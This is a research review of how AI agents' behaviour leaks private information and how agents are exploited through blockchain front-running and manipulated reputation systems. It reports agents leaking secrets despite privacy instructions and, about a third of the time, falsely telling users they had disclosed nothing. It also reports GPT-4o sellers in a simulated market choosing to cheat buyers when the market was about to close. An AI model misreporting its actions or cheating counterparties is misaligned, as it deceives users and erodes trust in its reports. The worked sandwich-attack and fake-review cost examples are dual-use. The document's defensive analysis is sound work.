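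Agents most often leaked users' occupations, subscription levels and account settings, and rarely revealed which bank or health provider a user had. They leaked a secret more often when an earlier task had required them to use it. Every session included a privacy instruction, so telling an agent to be careful wasn't enough to prevent leaks. In 18.1% of the sessions with a secret, the agent wrote a note to itself not to share the information, but it still revealed the secret in 56.7% of those. About a third of the time, agents that had leaked a secret told the user that they had disclosed nothing personal.

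The researchers built these simple websites themselves, and agents may behave differently on real ones. Still, the site only had to offer ordinary options and keep an access log. If the agent had posted a public review of the event or paid for it through a public ledger, others might have been able to see the choice too.

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, show how easily a study can appear to find private information leaking through agents' behavior when there may be no leak. They generated pairs of conversations among AI agents that differed only in a private value, such as an account number, and kept 244 pairs in which no agent disclosed it. They then used a classifier to predict which version was which from 33 features of the agents' behavior, such as how often they used tools. After five turns, its predictions were right 56.6% of the time, clearly better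 than chance.

But the researchers had always generated the same version first, so the classifier could have detected the order instead of the secret. Some of the strongest features also consistently pointed to one version over the other, although the labels were arbitrary. Accuracy was close to 50% after one turn and again after twenty. Ogundoyin and Ikram concluded that the result came from how they had built the data, and that a proper test should randomize the order.

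The researchers also checked about 179,000 cases to see whether someone could piece together a secret from messages that didn't contain it. Software flagged 550 possible successes, but the researchers examined them by hand and found that all were false. In the leaks they could confirm, one agent passed the secret directly to another. In up to 52% of scenarios in the main tests, secrets reached agents that the researchers had added to the original pair.

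The two studies may be compatible. In *AgentTell*, each secret made one of the available options more relevant, whereas an account number gives an agent little reason to behave differently. An agent's record probably reveals most about the facts that are useful for its task.

### Agents that remember their users

A personalized agent uses what it remembers about a person across many tasks, so an observer has several chances to learn the same fact. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outside party, such as a service provider, could recover these memories through ordinary requests, without seeing the agent's memory or asking about it. For example, if an agent recommends vegetarian restaurants when nobody has mentioned a diet, the outsider can ask it to arrange catering and see whether it chooses vegetarian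 food again.

The main experiment used four sets of personalization tasks and three memory systems, with up to 16 follow-up requests for each target. Li and colleagues checked the claims their method produced against what the memory held. The method's F1 score was 0.619 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.100 for the best of seven earlier attacks. Most of those attacks were designed to extract stored text or hidden prompts, so they had little to extract here.

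On a smaller set of targets, the first reply alone gave a score of 0.003. A fixed series of about 15 follow-up questions raised it to 0.281, and follow-up questions based on earlier answers raised it to 0.651. Someone who only reads a shared record can't choose the next question, so the fixed series is probably the better guide to what a reader could learn.

The method also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. With three requests per target, it averaged a score of 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the best alternative. The test was small, with 20 synthetic preferences per service, and the margins of error overlapped on Google's service. The researchers also selected only preferences they knew the service had stored, so the result doesn't show how much of a typical person's memory an outsider could recover.

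Li and colleagues then tried three defenses. Two checked each reply before the agent sent it, but after 16 follow-ups the method still recovered about 65% as much against one, and 90% as much against the other, as it did with no defense. The strictest defense compared each choice with what the agent would have done without knowing the user, and withheld choices that revealed too much about the user. It reduced the average score to 0.187. But no setting both stopped the leak and kept the agent as useful as before, because the choices that revealed the user's preferences were often the ones that made personalization worthwhile.

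Giving an agent memory can also make its record more revealing, according to *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026). The researchers created 300 simulated users from U.S. census survey records, each with 24 attributes such as age, income and citizenship. A language model played each user in 80 conversations with a support agent. The agent could read summaries of earlier conversations in one condition but not in the other. The researchers saved the same kind of summaries in both conditions, then asked a model to infer the user's attributes from the full set of summaries.

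For all four models that played the agent, the summaries revealed more about users by the later sessions if the agent could read them. The agents tended to repeat or assume things users had said before, and users then confirmed them or added details. In their opening messages, users disclosed attributes at nearly the same rate whether or not the agent had memory. After the agent replied, 18.5% of their messages stated an attribute outright if it had memory, compared with 12.1% if it didn't.

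Each disclosure also made later ones more likely. When Kaneko and colleagues removed every mention of certain attributes from the agents' replies for ten sessions, users later disclosed those attributes less often. The drop was about twice as large as expected from the effect on the next message alone.

Refusing to answer didn't stop the model from guessing users' attributes. In a version where users tried not to state their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss it 14 percentage points more often than those with it. After a refusal, the model leaned toward guessing that the user was uninsured, so it was right more often about people without insurance and wrong more often about people who had it. A mistaken guess could also stay in the record, because users would have to reveal the truth to correct it.

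Kaneko and colleagues gave agents one short instruction not to state, assume or ask users to confirm personal attributes unless the users raised them. In tests with two models, this cut leakage to about the level seen when agents had no memory. Replies were as helpful as before and kept most of their consistency with earlier conversations. A similarly simple instruction failed in *AgentTell*, perhaps because it barred agents from telling websites about the user but didn't explain that choosing an option could reveal something too.

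An agent's memory is normally private, so this loop harms the user mainly if the record leaks or another party gains access. The evidence from real people is also limited. In a pilot with eight participants, the researchers could at first infer more attributes for every participant when memory was on, but eight people are too few to show how large the effect usually is.

### What browsing records give away

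A research agent leaves a different kind of trail in its network traffic. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied what an internet provider, or an employer monitoring its own network, could learn from this traffic. They usually can't read encrypted pages, but can see which websites the agent visits, when, and how much data it receives. The agents in the study visited an average of about 65 to 145 domains, depending on the dataset of tasks, which made their activity stand out.

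Jeong and colleagues showed a language model a few browsing records paired with the requests that had produced them, then asked it to reconstruct the requests behind new records. On the main set of 20 test requests, another model scored the reconstructions 0.77 out of 1 for capturing the user's purpose and 0.74 for the type of source needed, but only 0.52 for naming the right subject. An observer could therefore often tell, for example, that someone wanted to compare medical treatments without knowing exactly which ones.

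To test whether browsing reveals personal traits, the researchers created synthetic profiles with 32 traits each and simulated a week of browsing for each profile, with three to five requests in each of seven sessions. At best, their method inferred 19 of the 32 traits with high accuracy, a result an observer should not expect to match routinely. A language model wrote the requests to reflect selected traits, so the link between traits and browsing may be stronger than it would be for real people.

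The attack still worked when the observer could see only 60% of the visited domains, but it assumes that the user doesn't hide traffic with a VPN or similar tool. Defenses that added decoy activity or sent the agent to fewer specialized sites reduced the attack's effectiveness by an average of 29%, with little loss in the quality of the agent's work.

Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* that a hostile website could also reconstruct much of a user's question and profile by watching which links an agent chose. Existing defenses that look for private text in outgoing messages made almost no difference, because the agent never sent any. A new defense that collects pages without using the user's private information, then selects among them locally, cut the attack's accuracy by about half.

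### Training agents to keep secrets

Developers can also train agents to reveal less. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues built a set of 10,298 examples in which an agent must protect its principal's interests. Some require the agent to withhold private information while bargaining, seeking redress or applying for something. Others test whether the agent resists misleading information from the other side.

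For the examples about secrets, a second language model plays the opponent. It is given the conversation but not the principal's private file, and tries to infer the private facts from the agent's reply. A judge rates how much of each fact the opponent could recover, from 0 to 1, and weights each fact from 1 to 3 by how damaging its disclosure would be. If a reply fully reveals a budget with weight 3 and hides a moving date with weight 1, its leakage score is 3/(3+1), or 75%. During training, the agent loses half a point for complete leakage but earns points for progress on the task, so it can't score well by saying nothing.

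The table shows average leakage before and after training, and when the researchers simply added instructions about loyalty.

| Model | Original | With instructions | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 54.2% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 19.3% | 5.6% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 56.5% | 13.0% |

All three models also made more progress on their tasks after training. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11.3% and GPT-5.5 leaked 19.3% without special instructions, so generally capable models can still leak private information. In one rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and lease requirements.

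The trained models leaked less without lying much more often. In samples of 500 replies from each model, no more than 3.1% contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after training. Two of the models kept more than 80% of their reduction in leakage against an opponent they had not trained with. Their remaining mistakes often came from saying too much, such as volunteering a private fact to support a request.

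The opponent didn't learn during training, and the test measured leakage one reply at a time. Someone with a shared record could combine small clues from many replies, as Li and colleagues did with recommendations. Training an agent to be careful with words may also do little to stop its offers from leaking information. An agent that never mentioned its budget could score well on this test and still reveal the budget through its offers to anyone who knew Rani's formula.

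## How are trading agents exploited on public blockchains?

An agent that trades on a public blockchain leaves a permanent record of every trade, and others can sometimes see its next order before it takes effect. Nearly all the losses that researchers have measured seem to come from pending orders that attackers could see. There is much less evidence of attackers profiting from trading histories: one small set of attacks, a simulation and a criminal case. Most of this evidence concerns rule-based bots, not language-model agents.

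### Why the order of transactions matters

Front-running pays because each trade changes the price for the next one, so an early place in the block can be worth money. The order hardly matters for simple payments.

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term MEV, originally short for "miner extractable value" because miners assembled Ethereum's blocks at the time. Ethereum no longer has miners, and the M now stands for "maximal".

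Bots were already competing in 2019 to have their transactions processed early. Miners favored transactions with higher fees, and a sender could replace a waiting transaction with a higher-fee version, so the public pool of waiting transactions became an auction. In one contest that Daian and colleagues recorded, a bot raised its bid by 15%, and a rival outbid it 0.055 seconds later.

Bots made some of their profits from other people's mistakes. In November 2018, someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market price, probably because of a programming error. A bot bought the token elsewhere on the exchange and sold it to that buyer in a single transaction, which would have canceled both trades if either had failed. Daian and colleagues estimated that bots had made at least $6 million from such risk-free trades.

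### A sandwich attack in numbers

In a sandwich attack, an attacker buys just before a victim's purchase and sells just after it, so the victim pays a higher price. The attack works especially well on automated market makers, programs that hold reserves of two tokens and trade with anyone. A common design sets the price so that the product of the two reserves stays constant.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency) and 2,000,000 USDC, and charges no fees. The product of the two balances is 2 billion, and the starting price of ETH is 2,000 USDC. An agent sends an order to spend 100,000 USDC on ETH. If nobody interferes, the pool ends up with 2,100,000 USDC and 2 billion ÷ 2,100,000 = 952.38 ETH, so the agent gets 47.62 ETH.

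An attacker who sees the order can spend 100,000 USDC first.

| Step | USDC in pool afterward | ETH in pool afterward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker buys | 2,100,000 | 952.38 | Attacker gets 47.62 ETH for 100,000 USDC |
| Agent buys | 2,200,000 | 909.09 | Agent gets 43.29 ETH for 100,000 USDC |
| Attacker sells | 2,090,498 | 956.71 | Attacker gets 109,502 USDC for 47.62 ETH |

The agent gets 9% less ETH than it would have, and the attacker gains about 9,500 USDC. If the pool charged 0.3% on every trade, a common rate, the attacker would still gain almost 8,900 USDC.

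The attacker needed only the size and direction of one pending order. It didn't have to know who sent the order or what the sender had done before, so an agent making its first trade is as vulnerable as one with a long history.

Traders usually limit the damage by attaching to each order a minimum amount they will accept. If the agent had set its minimum 1% below the expected 47.62 ETH, the attacker could have spent only about 10,300 USDC buying ahead of it and gained about 1,050 USDC, again ignoring fees. But the minimum is part of the order, so anyone who sees the order knows exactly how far they can push the price. An agent that always allows the same margin also reveals that margin through its past orders.

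Attackers often keep little of what their victims lose. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes a May 10, 2025 attack on a trader who was spending 0.83 ETH on a token called RATO. The trader received about 157 million RATO instead of 167 million. The attacker's two trades earned about $128, but the attacker paid $124 of that in fees and kept about $4. Most of the profit went to the builder, the party that assembled the block.

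### How much attackers take

That paper reports an average of more than 4,400 sandwich attacks a day on Ethereum between October 2022 and September 2024. Since then, many traders have moved to routes and networks that should make front-running harder, and attackers have followed them.

*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) counts attacks on orders with some protection of this kind. Its data cover six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026. The Ethereum row includes only orders that never entered the public pool.

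| Blockchain | Attacks | Bots | Profit after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $345.2 million |
| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | $643,000 |
| Ethereum, private orders | 30,607 | 7 | $255,000 |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $2,400 |
| Arbitrum | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Monad | 0 | 0 | $0 |

Solana accounts for almost all of the money, at an average of about $12 per attack. It sends each transaction to a few upcoming block producers instead of a public pool. Early in 2024, when a service run by the company Jito let outside traders see some of these transactions, attacks passed 100,000 a day. Jito closed the service that March, but attackers adapted and were still carrying out about 20,000 attacks a day in the latest period, which began in October 2025.

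Counts like these depend on how researchers define an attack, because a bot that trades all day will sometimes trade just before and just after someone else's order by chance. Heimbach and colleagues therefore counted a bot only if it had made at least 100 sandwiches, most of them were profitable, and they made up at least a quarter of its trading. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) found that on several networks built on top of Ethereum, most trades that looked like sandwiches in 2025 were not genuine attacks, and the median one lost money after costs.

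The same victim can lose money repeatedly. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found 2,932 attacks on privately sent Ethereum orders in the last two months of 2024. The attacks cost victims about $409,000, or $131 per order. One address was attacked 28 times, and two others more than 20 times each. Their owners may have traded predictably, or they may just have kept using a route that leaked their orders. These counts don't show how many of the victims were AI agents.

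### Attacking an order before it exists

An attacker that can't see an agent's order can still try to guess when the agent will trade and in which pool, and a shared history can help it guess both.

An attacker can sometimes profit even if most of its guesses are wrong. If the same pool charges a 0.3% fee, an attacker that buys ahead of the agent gains almost 8,900 USDC when it guesses right. If the agent never arrives and nobody else trades, the attacker sells its ETH back and loses only about 570 USDC in fees. Before network fees, it would break even if about 6% of its guesses were right.

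Other traders make this much riskier. The attacker's purchase raises the price in the pool to about 10% above the price elsewhere, so others can profit by selling ETH into the pool until the gap closes. If they did so whenever the agent failed to arrive, the attacker would be left with ETH worth about 5,000 USDC less than it paid, and would have to guess right more than a third of the time to profit. If they sold before the agent arrived, even a correct guess could earn nothing.

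Blind attacks should therefore work best on tokens that trade in only one pool, where nobody can make an easy profit by correcting the price. The attacks on private Ethereum orders fit this. Heimbach and colleagues found that 68% of the victims were trading a pair of tokens with no other active pool. Someone else had traded in the pool between the attacker's purchase and sale in 96% of the unprofitable attacks, but only 22% of the profitable ones.

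In those attacks, the bots probably had some information about the pending orders. Heimbach and colleagues found a clearer case of prediction on Base, which hides pending orders from outsiders. In early 2025, three wallets followed a fixed routine. About every two minutes, one of them spent a similar amount of ether on a different token, more than 230 times in all. A bot bought each token one or two blocks before the wallet did and sold it one or two blocks afterward.

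In three consecutive rounds, the bot gained 5.5%, 5.1% and 7.3%. It reinvested the proceeds each time, so its stake grew by 19% in about four minutes. But the stake was only about 1% of what the wallets were spending. Over 239 attacks, the bot succeeded 51% of the time and made $206 before fees.

Heimbach and colleagues could not directly observe how the bot worked. They inferred that it was predicting the trades because the wallets traded so regularly and the bot always traded in different blocks from its victims. The wallets kept changing tokens, so the bot also needed some way to tell which token would come next.

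Two more bots, probably run by the same operator, attacked predictable traders on Base in the spring of 2026. They carried out 1,448 attacks and made $941 before fees. However, they matched the fees their victims offered even when those were unusual, so they may also have been able to see part of the pending orders.

These sums are tiny compared with the $345 million that attackers made on Solana. The Base cases show that a regular pattern can be enough for an attack, but not that anyone has made large profits this way. A larger trader with the same habits would be a more valuable target.

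### Testing how well a history predicts trades

In *When AI Agents Meet MEV*, Ye, Xu and Wu (2026) simulated an attacker who predicted a trading agent's next trade from its past trades. The agent made money from price differences between blockchains. It traded about every ten time periods, in amounts of around 10,000, and usually took the same path from one blockchain to another. The attacker saw the agent's last 20 trades and predicted that the next one would come after the median past interval and take the most common past path.

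The researchers then added increasing amounts of randomness to the agent's timing, trade sizes and paths, and ran 30 trials at each level.

| Randomness | Timing predicted | Path predicted | Both predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 96.1% | 91.6% | 88.0% |
| 0.4 | 64.0% | 83.5% | 54.2% |
| 0.6 | 42.9% | 68.3% | 29.3% |
| 0.8 | 31.6% | 52.5% | 16.0% |
| 1.0 (maximum) | 25.6% | 31.4% | 7.6% |

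At each level, the last column is close to the product of the other two. An agent that randomizes both its timing and its path therefore gets much more protection than an agent that randomizes only one of them.

The agent was a simple rule that traded on a schedule, so the perfect score at the top of the table is unsurprising. The attacker's methods were equally simple, and a method that learned from the data might have predicted more accurately at the other levels. Ye and colleagues measured how often the attacker predicted correctly, not how much it earned. They recommend moderate randomness, between 0.4 and 0.6, because in their model it reduces the agent's profit only slightly.

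Whether that is enough to make a profit depends on the other traders in the market. In the pool example, an attacker with a 29% success rate would lose money if other traders quickly corrected the price. If nobody else was watching the pool, even a 7.6% success rate would be slightly above the break-even point.

A more realistic arbitrage agent would respond to prices instead of a clock, and might trade whenever the price gap between two blockchains passed a threshold. An observer could estimate that threshold from the agent's record. If the agent had traded at gaps of 0.05% and 0.06% but ignored one of 0.04%, its threshold would probably lie between 0.04% and 0.05%. The observer could then watch the same public prices to predict roughly when the agent would act.

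Trade sizes can reveal an agent's settings too. In Ye and colleagues' model, an agent that buys a token at price *p* on one blockchain to sell it on another chooses the trade size

*x* = *p*(*μ* − *p*) / (*λσ*²),

where *μ* is the price it expects when it sells, *σ*² is the variance of that price, and *λ* is how strongly its developer has told it to avoid risk. An observer who knows *x* and *p* and can estimate *μ* and *σ*² from market data can solve for *λ*, and then predict how large the agent's trades will be when conditions change. A real agent may not follow this formula, but any fixed rule for choosing trade sizes has the same weakness.

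Observers can also exploit an agent's transfers between blockchains, because a transfer shows up on the first blockchain before the money arrives on the second. Ye and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which arbitrage trades that relied on such a transfer took 242 seconds on average, compared with 9 seconds for traders who already held funds on both blockchains. If an agent's history shows that it always buys the same token after a transfer, a rival has about four minutes to buy that token first.

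### Profiling the attackers

Sandwich bots leave public records too. Heimbach and colleagues used them to show that nine of the twelve bots on Tron probably belonged to one operator. The same wallet first funded all nine, and no two ever attacked the same pool. Four also had addresses that began with the same characters, which is very unlikely to have happened by chance. On Ethereum, they attributed all seven bots to a single operator, partly because one bot usually stopped within a week of the next starting.

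Prosecutors allege that two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, studied sandwich bots and took about $25 million from the bots' owners in about 12 seconds in April 2023. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the charges, *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* (2024), the brothers planned the operation for months and "learned the trading behaviors of the victim traders".

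According to CryptoSlate's summary of the indictment, the brothers first sent test transactions as bait to see how the bots would respond. They then offered trades that looked like good targets for front-running. The bots bought hard-to-sell cryptocurrencies to profit from the price increase expected when the brothers' own purchases went through. The brothers exploited a flaw in MEV-Boost, software that most Ethereum validators use, to change the transactions and take the money the bots had put in.

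A sandwich bot is especially easy to bait because it has to react within seconds to strangers' orders and usually follows fixed rules about which ones to attack. The brothers used what they knew about the bots' habits to lure them into committing the $25 million, but they needed the software flaw to take it.

David Yakira, whose company Savannah Technologies ran some of the bots, testified at the trial. "You go to bed with $14 million, you wake up with nothing," he said, according to Insurance Journal. The defense argued that the brothers had used an aggressive but legitimate strategy in an unregulated market. In November 2025, after three weeks of trial and three days of deliberation, the jury could not agree and the judge declared a mistrial. One juror said they had agreed on the facts but struggled to apply the law.

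On November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement or act that mattered to the victims' decisions, and she ruled that prosecutors had not shown one. She also noted that the trades did not take place on a regulated market with rules against such conduct (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, 2026). *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) quotes her description of Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

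A court that does not treat baiting a bot as fraud seems even less likely to treat reading a public ledger and trading on a prediction as fraud, since the reader makes no statement to anyone. But this was one trial court's ruling on wire fraud and related charges, and Clarke said she was not deciding whether the brothers' conduct was moral or broke other laws. Regulated markets also have stricter rules. Daian and colleagues note that front-running is often illegal there, for example when a broker trades ahead of a client, although trading quickly on public news is not.

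Bots continue to fall for bait. Toon's outlet, Protos, has also reported that a well-known sandwich bot, JaredFromSubway.eth, lost $7.5 million to a trap.

### Positions that anyone can see

On some blockchains, outsiders can see what a trader holds as well as its past trades. This is most dangerous when the trader has borrowed money. Suppose an agent puts up $10,000 and borrows $90,000 to buy 50 ETH at $2,000 each. The exchange will sell the ETH automatically if the agent's own share falls below 5% of the position's value, which happens at a price of about $1,895.

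Anyone who can see the position and knows the exchange's rules can calculate that price. A rival could bet that ETH will fall, then sell enough of it to push the price down to $1,895. The forced sale would push the price lower still, and the rival would profit from its bet. The agent's position works like a large sell order with a public trigger price, so the rival doesn't need to predict the agent's behavior.

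Moving the price of a major cryptocurrency by 5% would cost far more than a rival could gain from a position this small. The tactic makes more sense against very large positions or in obscure tokens whose prices move easily.

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) describes Alpha Arena, a live test in which language-model agents trade from public addresses on Hyperliquid, a blockchain-based exchange. Rivals could follow these trades, but that doesn't show that anyone has traded against the agents. The project managed only $42,400 at the end of November 2025, so trading against them would hardly be worth the effort. The paper also cites theoretical work showing that public wallet addresses leave investment agents open to front-running.

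### How few agents trade on their own

Many projects that advertise AI trading agents may not have an agent that a rival could exploit. Yu and colleagues started with more than 1,900 cryptocurrency projects tagged as AI and found 1,035 that presented themselves as trading or investment agents. They then examined ten in detail, chosen to cover different strategies and levels of openness:

- **Active trading.** Only three projects, Axelrod, Eliza and Alpha Arena, traded actively with pooled money.
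- **Passive investment.** Two put money into vaults and similar products that earn a return.
- **Advice or simulation.** The other five suggested trades or simulated them without trading independently.

Ten hand-picked projects can't show what share of all agents trade, but these were among the largest of their kind.

Even for the four projects with public blockchain addresses, the researchers could not confirm that a program was making the trades. A ledger shows which wallet signed a transaction, but not whether a person approved it. An observer can profile the wallet either way, but its past trades are a less reliable guide to its future ones if a person sometimes steps in.

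Eliza runs on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents. Each owner chooses from more than 90 optional plugins, including the ones that allow trading. That choice isn't public, which makes an agent harder to predict from the framework's code alone. Members of the ElizaOS team told the researchers that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight and specialized information.

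The projects that were easiest to watch also had little money to take. Eliza managed about $139,000. Giza, a passive investment service, managed $6.9 million, but across 30,000 agents, an average of about $230 each. Those agents used their customers' individual wallets, which outsiders would find much harder to link together.

The survey covers October 2024 to November 2025, and language models have improved a lot since then. More of them may now trade without supervision and with larger sums. If so, the bots that already attack human traders could attack these models in the same way, without any information about how language models behave.

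## How are reputation systems for agents manipulated?

The adversaries described so far mostly used records without changing them. When a record consists of other people's opinions, an adversary can also change it by praising itself, smearing rivals or starting again under a new name. Even if a system blocks false ratings, an adversary can exploit the true ones, for example by finding customers who never complain and cheating only them.

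### Ways to falsify a reputation

Researchers still classify attacks on reputation systems using a 2009 survey by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru. In self-promotion, an agent's owner raises its score, usually with reviews from other accounts that the owner controls. In slander, an attacker posts false complaints about a rival. In whitewashing, an agent with a bad record abandons its identity and returns under a new one. The survey also covers attacks that combine these methods and attacks that overload a reputation system so that nobody can use it.

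Sybil identities help with nearly all of these attacks. If a system gives every account one vote, someone with a thousand accounts has a thousand votes. Charging for new identities would limit this, but honest newcomers would have to pay too.

An owner can also buy an identity with a good reputation rather than discard one with a bad reputation, because an ERC-8004 agent's reputation transfers with its token. The ledger records the sale, but not whether the buyer now runs a cheaper or dishonest model under the same identity.

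### What a good score costs

A common way to turn ratings into a score is the Beta reputation score, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002:

score = (good ratings + 1) / (all ratings + 2).

A beta reputation system estimates the chance that an agent's next deal will go well. It starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which has the same effect as giving each agent one good and one bad rating in advance. A new agent therefore scores 0.5, and one good rating raises its score to 0.67 instead of 1.

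Suppose a bakery's agent buys only from mills that score at least 0.9, where the score is the number of good ratings plus one, divided by the total number of ratings plus two. A mill with eight good ratings and no bad ones scores 9/10, which is enough. Xiong and colleagues found that the median cost of posting a review on Base was $0.0027, so a dishonest mill could reach 0.9 with eight fake reviews for about two cents. Each genuine complaint would take nine more fake reviews to offset, which would cost another 2.4 cents. A dishonest reviewer could also lower an honest mill's score. A mill with 98 good ratings and no bad ones scores 0.99, and 11 false complaints, costing about three cents in total, would push it below 0.9.

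The formula works well when each rating independently reports a real deal, but if one person can write all the ratings, the score mainly measures how many ratings that person has paid for.

ERC-8004's summary function is even easier to manipulate. It takes a plain average of the reviews from whichever clients the reader selects, and a review's value can be any number up to 10³⁸. The most-reviewed agent in Xiong and colleagues' data had 1,552 reviews with an average of 99.9. If a reader included the attacker's wallet among the selected clients, a single review of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

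Capping values at 100 would prevent this particular attack, but the median agent rated on a 0-to-100 scale would still need only one more perfect review to reach an average of 90. Using the median review instead of the average would be safer because an attacker would then need to control about half of an agent's reviews, though at these prices for fake reviews, an attacker could afford that too.

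### Fake reviews on ERC-8004

Xiong and colleagues collected every review on three blockchains from the registries' launch in early 2026 to May 13. A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees, so they looked for Sybil reviewers by tracing who first sent currency to each reviewer's wallet. They followed the chain of funding back and flagged reviewers whose money came from the same original source. They also linked groups across blockchains when the same address had funded both.

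| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Agents with reviews | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Share of those agents with no reviews left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

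On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged wallets wrote nearly all the reviews. On Ethereum, flagged reviewers concentrated on the agents that customers were most likely to choose. They reviewed 81% of the rated agents with a valid registration file and a declared service, compared with 26% of all rated agents. When such an agent also had reviews from unflagged reviewers, removing those from flagged reviewers typically lowered its score by 16 points.

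Flagged reviews weren't always flattering, though. On BNB Smart Chain, agents that kept some reviews after the removal typically gained 9 points.

The reviewers' behavior suggests that many were automated. On BNB Smart Chain, a single source funded 20 wallets that together wrote 21,863 reviews, about three quarters of the blockchain's total. Most of these reviews gave a score of 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents. All but one of these wallets then stopped making transactions.

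Still, a shared source of money doesn't prove shared control. Customers of a cryptocurrency exchange may all receive their first funds from one of its wallets, and a company that sets up agents for its customers may fund them all. The method excludes funders that are smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but an exchange's ordinary wallet could still make unrelated customers look like one group. Xiong and colleagues call the groups candidates for coordination.

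The method can also miss fakes. The operator of the 80 wallets on Base paid them through a smart contract, so the main rule would have missed the link. The researchers found it in a separate analysis. An attacker could also avoid detection by funding each wallet from a different source.

On Base, 669 reviews cite an x402 payment that really took place, and at least 612 of these came from flagged reviewers. Those reviewers may have paid their own agents to make the reviews look real, or the method may have flagged genuine customers. The payment records can't distinguish between these explanations, because all but one of the payments went into a shared holding account that doesn't show which agent the money was for.

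Other evidence against the reviews doesn't depend on the flags. Depending on the blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of reviews had neither a payment record nor a link to a task. During the study, 94% of reviewers on Base made no payments of the kind x402 uses. Some may have used free services or paid another way, but a reader can't tell them from people who never used the agent.

Little money was at stake. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70 in total, about 259 times the cost of a fake review. The study doesn't establish whether anyone lost money by trusting a manipulated score.

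### Cheating customers who won't complain

A seller with a genuine record can use other people's ratings to choose its victims. Suppose a mill has 100 customers, and the ledger shows that ten of them give every supplier full marks. If the mill ships damp flour only to those ten, its Beta score stays at 0.99. Buyers with short histories are also good targets because they may not know what good service looks like.

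In 2000, Dellarocas analyzed sellers that treat some buyers worse than others, which he called discrimination. He proposed that marketplaces hide traders' identities from each other so sellers couldn't choose whom to cheat. On ERC-8004, reviewers' wallets are public, so any seller can look up how a potential customer has rated others. The learning agent in Song and colleagues' experiment similarly recognized the two partners that cooperated with everyone.

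Sellers can also punish buyers for honest complaints. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels studied this on eBay, where buyers and sellers used to rate each other. A buyer who left a bad rating risked getting one back, which discouraged complaints and made sellers look better than they were. In 2008, eBay stopped letting sellers leave negative ratings for buyers.

A buyer's decision can change even if only some of the earlier unhappy buyers stay silent. If ten of a mill's 100 sales go wrong and every buyer reports honestly, the mill's Beta score is 0.89, just too low for the bakery. If five of the ten unhappy buyers don't report, the score rises to 0.94, which is high enough for the bakery.

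The same pressure could arise between agents. An ERC-8004 seller could refuse a client that left a bad review, or charge it more next time. If the client is also a registered agent, the seller's owner can use another wallet to give it a bad review in return. The seller could also offer a refund if the client revokes the bad review, because the registry's summary leaves out revoked reviews.

### Choosing when to cheat

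A good reputation is worth protecting only while there is future business to lose. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models when an agent would gain more by exploiting its reputation than by keeping it. People already do this. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of eBay in which negative feedback about sellers rose by 44% before they left the site.

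Lei and colleagues tested whether language models would exploit such opportunities. In their simulated market, ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on the 2024 model GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. The sellers knew when the market would end. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller could earn $6 by passing off a low-quality product as high-quality. Buyers learned a product's true quality only after paying, and then gave the seller a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

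To measure intent, the researchers interviewed every seller in every round about five weaknesses of reputation systems, based on a 2009 paper by Kerr and Cohen. Each question offered an exploitative option and an honest one. The researchers kept the answers out of the sellers' memories so that the questions wouldn't affect later trading.

| Weakness | How a seller can exploit it | Exploitative answers |
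|---|---|---|
| Exit | Cheat just before leaving the market | 100% |
| Re-entry | Drop a bad name and return under a new one | 63% |
| Initial window | Cheat before buyers have any ratings to consult | 43% |
| Value imbalance | Build a good record on cheap sales, then cheat on expensive ones | 23% |
| Reputation lag | Cheat before the latest ratings become visible | 16% |

Every seller chose to cheat every time it answered the exit question, but the wording made this likely. Each seller had to imagine that the market was about to close and that the seller's own reputation would disappear, then choose between switching to low quality to maximize profit and staying honest. Maximizing profit was already the only objective in the sellers' instructions. The re-entry question was also leading, because it described every seller as having many bad reviews from past fraud, whether or not this was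 true.

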